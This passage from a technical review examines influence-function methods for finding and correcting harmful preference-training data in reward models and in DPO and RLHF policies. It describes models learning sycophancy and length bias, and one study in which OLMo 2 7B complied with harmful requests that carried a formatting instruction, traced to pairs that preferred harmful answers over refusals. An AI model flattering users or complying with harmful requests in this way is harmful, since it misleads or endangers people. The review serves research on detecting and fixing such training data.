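Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the pairs without seeing the labels. They considered 47 of the 100 pairs flagged with the length query mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. With the sycophancy query, the numbers were 55 and 33. This is good evidence that the flagged pairs contain many real errors. For the length query, a stricter comparison would have drawn the random pairs only from those in which people preferred the longer response.

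In a simulation, they used the scores to correct a labeller instead of a dataset. A non-expert judged 8,218 pairs by a weighted sum of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but with the wrong weights. The researchers scored those pairs against 432 pairs labelled with an expert's weights, then fitted new weights that separated the helpful pairs from the harmful ones. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2.

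None of these tests isolates the effect of curvature, because the baselines did not include a plain inner product of gradients. DataInf may not differ much from that baseline here, because its correction can be substantial in only a few directions per layer and the 15,000 gradients probably vary in many more. DataInf also uses unscaled loss gradients, so its correction comes mostly from pairs that the model gets wrong, as with the empirical Fisher. With λ = 0.01 and ∇m of length 1, a pair with p = 0.05 reduces its own simple inverse by 99% along its gradient, while a pair with p = 0.95 reduces it by only 20%. If the correction is small overall, this bias does little harm, and the good detection results are weak evidence that the inverse is accurate. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their estimates with exact ones for a model of this size.

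### What happened when they flipped the labels back

Detecting a bad label does not require an accurate prediction of what retraining would do. Min and colleagues also retrained their reward models after flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. In the length experiment, flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response, and lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the other validation pairs. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall accuracy of 47% before the flips and 49% after, neither better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also has an overall accuracy of 49%. Flipping the labels clearly shifted the model towards shorter responses, but these figures are poor evidence that it got better at predicting people's preferences.

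The sycophancy results are easier to interpret. After 6.26% of the labels were flipped, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 pairs used as the query and fell from 74% to 68% on the 150 pairs where people had preferred the more sycophantic response. Across both sets, accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% of the model trained on the original labels.

An influence score predicts the effect of removing a pair, which differs from the effect of flipping its label. Removal takes away the gradient −(1 − p)∇m. Flipping replaces it with p∇m, a total change of ∇m. To first order, dividing the score by 1 − p therefore gives the effect of flipping. The two effects are almost equal at p = 0.05, but at p = 0.95 flipping has 20 times the effect of removal. The original scores may still be better for finding labeling errors, since they give more weight to labels that the model assigns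 low probability.

### Pruning preference data with conjugate gradients

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared influence scores with plain gradient similarity. They trained a reward model, Llama-3.2-1B with about 1.2 million trainable LoRA parameters, on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries without the source texts. They used 100 validation pairs as queries and averaged each training pair's scores over them. They then removed a share of the training pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

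Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all the data, but with 1,000 test pairs this difference is not statistically significant. Removing pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing random pairs. Gradient similarity was better than influence scores at identifying helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% with the most helpful influence scores reduced it only to about 56%.

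Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for detecting harmful pairs than helpful ones. They speculate that harmful pairs lie in steep parts of the loss, while helpful pairs lie in flat parts where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity. The Bradley-Terry formulas give little support to this. With a linear last layer, a pair with p = 0.05 adds as much curvature as one with p = 0.95 and the same features. In flat directions, the damped inverse is close to 1/λ, or 100 at their λ of 0.01, so it enlarges those directions relative to steep ones.

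The two methods' rankings agreed strongly on the worst pairs but hardly more than chance on the best, which also complicates the explanation. If both methods selected nearly the same harmful pairs, removing those pairs should have had nearly the same effect, and the difference in accuracy could be mostly noise.

The solver may have caused the poor result for helpful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used conjugate gradients but estimated the Hessian from a new batch of 20 pairs at every iteration, so the method was no longer guaranteed to converge. The Gauss-Newton part of a 20-pair estimate has curvature in at most 20 directions out of 1.2 million. Noise from the changing batches could therefore have obscured a correct ranking.

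They also used the full Hessian, which may not have been positive definite. LoRA multiplies two thin matrices and normally starts with one of them at zero. At that point, the gradient with respect to the other matrix is zero, so G has no curvature in that matrix's directions, while R still has terms linking the two matrices. Unless those terms cancel across pairs, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Training lasted about 200 steps at a low learning rate, so the model may have stayed close to this point. It is unclear whether a λ of 0.01 was large enough to offset any negative eigenvalues. Repeating the comparison with G, a fixed set of pairs and several training seeds would be a much better test of whether curvature helps.

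### Reweighting the data and retraining

The strongest retraining result for a reward model comes from a method related to the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model on a public preference dataset. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted responses. They measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the correct response has the favoured style in Easy pairs and the incorrect response has it in Hard pairs.

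As in that method, they used covariances across sampled models to estimate how giving a training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of the benchmark. They then solved for the weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard pairs, and retrained with those weights. Over five seeds, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14 points, as intended, and the benchmark average hardly changed. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

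The weights also explained a side effect, a collapse in accuracy on prompts that sound unsafe but should be answered. They showed that a small class of training pairs was the main cause, and an ablation confirmed this. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in Llama 3.1 8B, so the weights partly reflect the data rather than one model's curvature.

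Every query in this experiment was a loss on preference pairs, so it depended only on differences in reward. The study provides much better evidence than a detection curve does that local measurements can guide retraining. However, its main comparisons were with the unmodified model and with SteerRM, a method that reduces style bias without retraining. Measuring how much the curvature contributed would require retraining with weights calculated in the same way from plain gradient inner products.

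## Policies trained on preferences

Developers change what a language model writes by training its policy, the probability it gives to each possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it against a reward model fitted to those pairs. An influence score contains one inverse curvature matrix for a DPO policy, but two when it traces an RLHF policy back to a preference pair.

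### The DPO margin

DPO turns reward modelling and reinforcement learning into a single optimisation problem, and *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the policy does not have to generate responses during training. The loss on a pair is still −log σ(m), but the margin now comes from the policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training:

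m = β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))].

The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward, and the positive constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference.

With this margin, the reward-model formulas apply unchanged. The gradient is −(1 − p)∇m, and each pair contributes p(1 − p)∇m∇mᵀ to G. The reference policy affects both only through p, because its probabilities do not depend on the parameters being trained. Before the first training step, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so p = ½ for every pair and the empirical Fisher equals G. The two matrices can differ as training makes the policy more confident.

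The approximation also depends on β. Since ∇m contains a factor of β, G scales with β² and the residual term R with β. If p and the derivatives of the log-probabilities stay the same, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes R 10 times as large and a fixed damping λ 100 times as large relative to G.

G is exact for a log-linear policy, π(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y))/Z(x), where φ is a fixed feature vector and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so m = β(θ − θ_ref)·Δφ, where Δφ is the difference between their features. This is linear in θ, so R is zero and

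H = G = (β²/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔφᵢΔφᵢᵀ.

A neural policy's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so R generally remains.

As with reward models, queries should compare two responses, because preference pairs constrain the probability of a single response only weakly. If a policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair and moves the freed probability to text outside the dataset, the margin between them does not change.

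### What counts as the output

To form a Gauss-Newton matrix G, we have to choose which part of the calculation to treat as the model's output. If the output is the margin m, the loss −log σ(m) is convex in it, so G has no negative eigenvalues. Using the log-probabilities of the two whole responses gives the same matrix, because the margin is linear in them.

Token logits are the usual outputs for a language model, but the guarantee does not hold for them. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so it is concave in the logits. The DPO loss falls as the log-probability of the rejected response falls, so each token in that response can add negative curvature.

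Consider a token in the rejected response, after the two responses have diverged. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens there and gives the one that appears a probability s. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is

β(1 − p)(1 − s) · [βp(1 − s) − s].

The margin version of G includes only the first term in the brackets; the second comes from the softmax. With β = 0.1 and p = ½, the total is negative for any s above 0.048. At s = ½ it is −0.0119, while the margin version gives +0.0006.

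The problem arises only after the responses diverge. Through the first differing token, both responses have the same context and therefore the same logits, so the sums of exponentials cancel and the margin is linear in the logits. For one-token answers, G therefore has no negative eigenvalues with either choice of output. For longer answers, the margin is nonlinear even if only the last layer is trainable. A reward model with frozen features, by contrast, has G = H.

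The token-logit version includes softmax curvature that the margin version leaves in R, so it may be closer to the Hessian. But like the Hessian, it can have negative eigenvalues, which damping must outweigh. The argument from the proximal Bregman response function also fails, because the divergence that function minimises can be negative if the loss is not convex in the outputs. The argument holds with the margin as the output, but the divergence then only keeps the predicted preferences on the training pairs close to their old values, and only damping limits changes to the policy's other text.

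Software for language models may sample next tokens from the policy, which gives the Fisher matrix for next-token prediction. That matrix is the curvature of a different loss from DPO's. To estimate G for DPO, the program should instead sample which response is preferred, as for a reward model.

### Choosing ties by influence

DPO policies can learn to favour features that predict people's choices without making a response better, such as length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, counter this by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features, and a coin flip decides which one is labelled preferred. They use influence scores to choose the ties that should most reduce the policy's reliance on these features. They measure this reliance as the mean square of the part of the margin that the features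 account for.

If we average a tie's loss over both possible labels, the gradient is (p − ½)∇m. A tie therefore has no effect if the policy gives both responses the same implicit reward.

The first test used a log-linear policy with 20 features, 1,000 ordinary pairs and 500 candidate ties. Moya and colleagues trained the policy until its gradient was almost exactly zero, then computed the scores with the exact Hessian and no damping. They added each tie separately, refitted the policy and measured the change in reliance. The predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and the correct sign for 99.8% of ties. This confirms the influence formula under its assumptions, but does not test an approximate matrix, because H and G are the same here.

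For neural models, they used the margin version of G with damping. They estimated it from k = 1,000 of the 5,000 ordinary pairs and set λ to about 5% of its largest eigenvalue. Let U be the matrix with rows √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))∇mᵢ, so that G = UᵀU/k. The Woodbury identity gives

(G + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · [I − Uᵀ(UUᵀ + kλI)⁻¹U],

which requires inverting only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, even with millions of parameters. The solution is exact for the sampled, damped matrix, apart from rounding.

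They compared influence with a much simpler rule that ranks ties by the size of their margin, |m|, and needs only forward passes. To justify this rule, they proved that a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2) if the differences between tied responses follow a suitable Gaussian distribution.

The experiments use Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned with LoRA on two tasks. In the hotel task, the better hotel depends on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, usually match its quality in the training data. In the emoji task, the safe response is always preferred and usually contains more emojis. The table gives the results after adding 500 of the 2,000 candidate ties and retraining. Accuracy is measured on test pairs in which the irrelevant features are unrelated to quality, and reliance is the mean squared margin on held-out ties.

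| Ties added | Hotels, accuracy | Hotels, reliance | Emojis, accuracy | Emojis, reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.4 | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| Random | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| Highest influence | 93.1% | 1.25 | 79.5% | 3.36 |
| Largest margin | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |

The margin rule matched influence on hotels and did better on emojis. With only three seeds, the 95% intervals for reliance overlap on emojis, but a single run with the larger model Qwen3-4B gave the same order.

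This does not show that the curvature matrix was inaccurate, because in the log-linear test the margin rule also performed about as well as scores computed with the exact Hessian. Much of the variation in influence comes from the size of a tie's gradient, which depends on the margin, and the researchers had constructed the ties so that the two responses differed only in irrelevant features. In the emoji task, the responses in every tie differ in the number of emojis, so most ties probably push the policy in a similar direction. In that case, accounting for curvature would improve the ranking little, and errors in estimating it could make the ranking worse. The responses in ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so a large margin is a much poorer guide to a pair's influence.

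The experiment also provides little evidence about whether using curvature helped. With λ at 5% of the largest eigenvalue, the inverse can weight one direction at most 21 times as heavily as another, and any direction with less than 0.5% of the largest curvature gets nearly the same weight as a flat one. Moya and colleagues did not compare their results with a plain inner product of gradients, which would have shown how much this limited correction contributed.

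They compared retraining from the original model with continuing from the trained one, which is the warm-start gap described earlier. In the log-linear model, the choice made no difference. With Llama on the hotel task, adding 100 ties chosen by the margin rule gave 67.3% accuracy after continued training and 55.9% after retraining, on test pairs that reverse the usual correlation. With all 2,000 ties, continued training gave 80.2% and retraining gave 95.3%. Continued training also left reliance above its starting value, although the scores had predicted a fall. Part of that rise may come from the extra epoch on the ordinary pairs, since the model had not converged after the first.

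### Attribution for DPO without a Hessian

Other work on DPO omits the Hessian. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reduces the influence score to the inner product of a pair's gradient with the average validation gradient. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) adapts LESS, a gradient-similarity method that rescales each parameter's gradient as the Adam optimiser does. Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so the rescaling adjusts for scale but ignores how parameters interact.

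One study examined OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose DPO dataset has 378,341 pairs. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In many of the pairs ranked as most responsible for this behavior, the preferred response was a harmful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. The study repeated the DPO training with the top-ranked pairs removed or their labels switched. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.6% with the original dataset. The activation probe compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients.

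| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Activation probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 3,000 pairs that LESS ranked highest, under 1% of the data, halved the rate of harmful responses. Gradient similarity can therefore find influential preference pairs without a Hessian. But removing 30,000 pairs by the same ranking worked less well, which Xiao and Aranguri attribute to noisy gradients for pairs less similar to the query. They did not test a ranking that uses an inverse curvature matrix, so the results don't show whether one would have done better.

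The results for switched labels conflict with the first-order theory, which predicts that switching a pair's label has at least as much effect as removing the pair. Switching the labels of the top 3,000 pairs had much less effect than removing them under all three targeted rankings. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of corrected labels is needed to outweigh the noise. Differences between training runs could also contribute, since the reported error bars cover only variation between prompts.

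### Two inverses for a policy trained against a reward model

In RLHF, a preference pair affects the policy only through the reward model. Let w be the reward model's parameters and θ the policy's. Training the policy usually means minimising

J_π(θ, w) = −E[r_w(x, y)] + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response sampled from the policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Removing a pair changes the reward model by about Δw = (1/n) · H_r⁻¹g, where H_r is the Hessian of its training loss. The policy's objective then changes, and its minimum moves to a point where the gradient with respect to θ is again zero. To first order this requires

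H_π Δθ − BΔw = 0, with B = E[∇_θ log π · (∇_w r)ᵀ],

where H_π is the Hessian of J_π with respect to θ. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by the query gradient gives a predicted change of

(1/n) · q·H_π⁻¹·B·H_r⁻¹·g.

B describes how a change in the rewards alters the policy's gradient. We estimate it from responses sampled from the policy, not from the preference pairs. Raising the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount does not change the gradient, because ∇_θ log π averages to zero over the policy's responses.

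Errors in the two matrices multiply. With one parameter in each model, underestimating both curvatures by 20% makes the score 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times too large. If one is 20% too small and the other 20% too large, the errors nearly cancel and the factor is 1.04. With many parameters, suppose the approximations are accurate within factors of 1 ± ε_r and 1 ± ε_π in every direction. The factor ε/(1 − ε) in the earlier error bound then becomes

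δ_r + δ_π + δ_rδ_π, where δ = ε/(1 − ε) for each matrix.

When both errors are 20%, this is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for one matrix. The two-stage score also has no counterpart to self-influence, which has the same sign for any positive definite matrix, because the query gradient comes from the policy and the training gradient comes from the reward model. They are therefore never the same vector.

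### How small reward errors become large policy changes

If the policy could represent any distribution, the minimum of J_π would have a closed form, which we can find by solving the implicit-reward formula for π:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

Substituting this into J_π turns the objective into β·KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. If the policy reaches π*, H_π is therefore exactly βF, where F is the Fisher matrix with whole responses sampled from the policy. If the policy does not reach π*, H_π has another term that depends on how much r − β·log(π/π_ref) still varies between responses. This term plays the same role as R, with this variation in place of the output errors.

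The closed form also gives the log-probability ratio of two responses:

log(π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β.

Any error in the reward difference between two responses is divided by β in their log-probability ratio. With β = 0.05, an error of 0.02 shifts that ratio by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 1.5. DPO amplifies errors in the same way, since its implicit reward is β times a log-probability ratio.

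For example, suppose the two responses in every pair differ by only 0.1 in some feature, and the reward model gives each a probability of ½. The curvature along the feature's weight is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, and each training gradient has size 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, removing one pair shifts the weight by about 0.002, and removing ten pairs whose gradients have the same sign shifts it by about 0.02. The log-probability ratio of two policy responses that differ by 1 in this feature then changes by 0.4. Adding a damping of 0.01 to the reward model's curvature would lower the predicted change to 0.08.

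The amplification does not change the ranking of training pairs, because it multiplies both the true effect and the error by 1/β. It does matter when we predict the size of a change or choose the damping λ. The policy's curvature is βF, so λ has to be small relative to βF, not just F.

With the closed form, we can also predict how often the policy shows some behaviour without inverting H_π. If h is 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, its average changes by about

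(1/β) · Cov(h, Δr),

where Δr is the predicted change in reward and the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and removing some pairs raises their rewards by 0.02 relative to the others. With β = 0.05, the predicted rate is 13.6%, and the exact rate under the closed form is 14.2%. The linear prediction is much worse for large changes. A relative increase of 0.2 would give a predicted rate of 46%, but the exact rate is 86%.

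These formulas assume that the policy can represent π* and that training reaches it. A neural policy shares its parameters across prompts, so changing one response also changes others. Predicting those effects requires H_π.

### Multi-stage influence with EK-FAC

Researchers have computed scores with two inverse matrices for a different pair of stages. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. To link the stages, they assume that fine-tuning includes a penalty of (α/2)·‖θ − θ_pre‖², where θ_pre is the pretrained model. The score is then

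q·(H_fine + αI)⁻¹·H_pre⁻¹·g,

where H_fine and H_pre are the Hessians of the fine-tuning and pretraining losses. Differentiating the fine-tuning condition also gives a factor of α, which their formula omits, but this does not affect the ranking. In practice they replace each Hessian with a damped EK-FAC approximation and absorb α into the damping.

This chain is simpler than RLHF because both stages use the same parameters. The matrix linking the two stages is a multiple of the identity. In RLHF, the reward model changes the policy's objective, and B has to be estimated from the policy's responses.

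Bao and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to find sentences stating the facts that a 560-million-parameter model was asked about. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, two-stage EK-FAC did better than single-stage EK-FAC, text search and plain gradient similarity. At 10⁻⁴, the differences between the gradient methods were small. Bao and colleagues did not retrain the model without the top-ranked sentences, so the test shows that the scores can be used to find relevant text, but not that this text caused the answers.

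Relevant text can contradict the answer. Another model generated the answer that fortune cookies came from China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest influence, fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition, and bakers in Kyoto had made a similar cookie in the 19th century.

They also checked single-stage EK-FAC scores on a small transformer against scores from conjugate gradients. The rank correlation was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for plain gradient similarity. If both stages of a chain have errors like these, the combined score could be considerably less accurate, but they did not measure this.

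### When the policy generates its own training data

The two-stage formula assumes the policy's training reaches a minimum. Most RLHF uses online reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating responses and updating the policy. Removing a response from one round changes the policy, which then generates different responses in the next round. An ordinary influence function keeps the rest of the training data fixed, so it doesn't account for this change.

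*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of changing data by treating each round of training separately, since the data within a round are fixed. Each record's score is the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of a target, such as the expected reward, so the method needs no curvature matrix. The most harmful records tended to have wrong estimates of the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. Filtering out harmful records improved training on standard control tasks and in RLHF.

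Scores for a single round can be misleading about the final policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found examples in a lunar-landing simulation that looked harmful within a round but helped in the long run. Their method tracks how the removal of one record changes the parameters through all later updates. If Δ is the response of the parameters and Δ₀ its value at the start of the current round, each update changes it to

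Δ ← (I − ηH)Δ + ΓΔ₀,

where η is the step size and H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The first term is the same as in unrolled differentiation. The second accounts for new data, because Γ describes how a change in the policy alters the records it will generate.

The method multiplies by the Hessian instead of inverting it, so errors in low-curvature directions matter much less. If the true curvature is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, inverting the estimate would halve that direction's contribution. Over 100 updates with a step size of 0.01, the recursion gives 0.980 instead of 0.990, an error of 1%. A negative eigenvalue is also less of a problem over a few rounds.

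Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots by removing subsets of the data and retraining for two rounds. The updated policy generated new data for the second round. The table gives the linear datamodelling scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Hessian products, ignoring changes in the data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Hessian products, including changes in the data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

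Tracking the later updates helped, but accounting for the new data made almost no difference. With only two rounds, the changes in the data had little time to accumulate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be larger in other settings. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, they replaced the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix and used the scores to filter the training data. With filtering, the model reached given levels of toxicity more than three times as fast as with standard training. This shows that the scores are useful for filtering, but it doesn't show how accurately the Gauss-Newton matrix predicted the effect of removing a record.

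The rewards in these experiments came from the environment or a fixed classifier, so no preference pair could affect them. None of the studies discussed here tests the whole chain from preference data to policy. Testing it would require removing preference pairs, retraining the reward model, training a new policy against it, and comparing the change in the policy's behaviour with the two-stage prediction. Each stage would need several seeds, because reinforcement learning adds its own noise to the reward model's.

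Testing the first stage separately takes much less computation. We can retrain the reward model without the selected pairs, then use the old and new reward models to score responses already sampled from the policy. The differences show whether H_r⁻¹ predicts the change in reward on the policy's own responses, which can differ greatly from the preference data. Weighting each response by exp(Δr/β) then estimates how the policy's behaviour would change under the closed form. This estimate becomes unreliable if a few responses carry most of the weight, and it does not test H_π.
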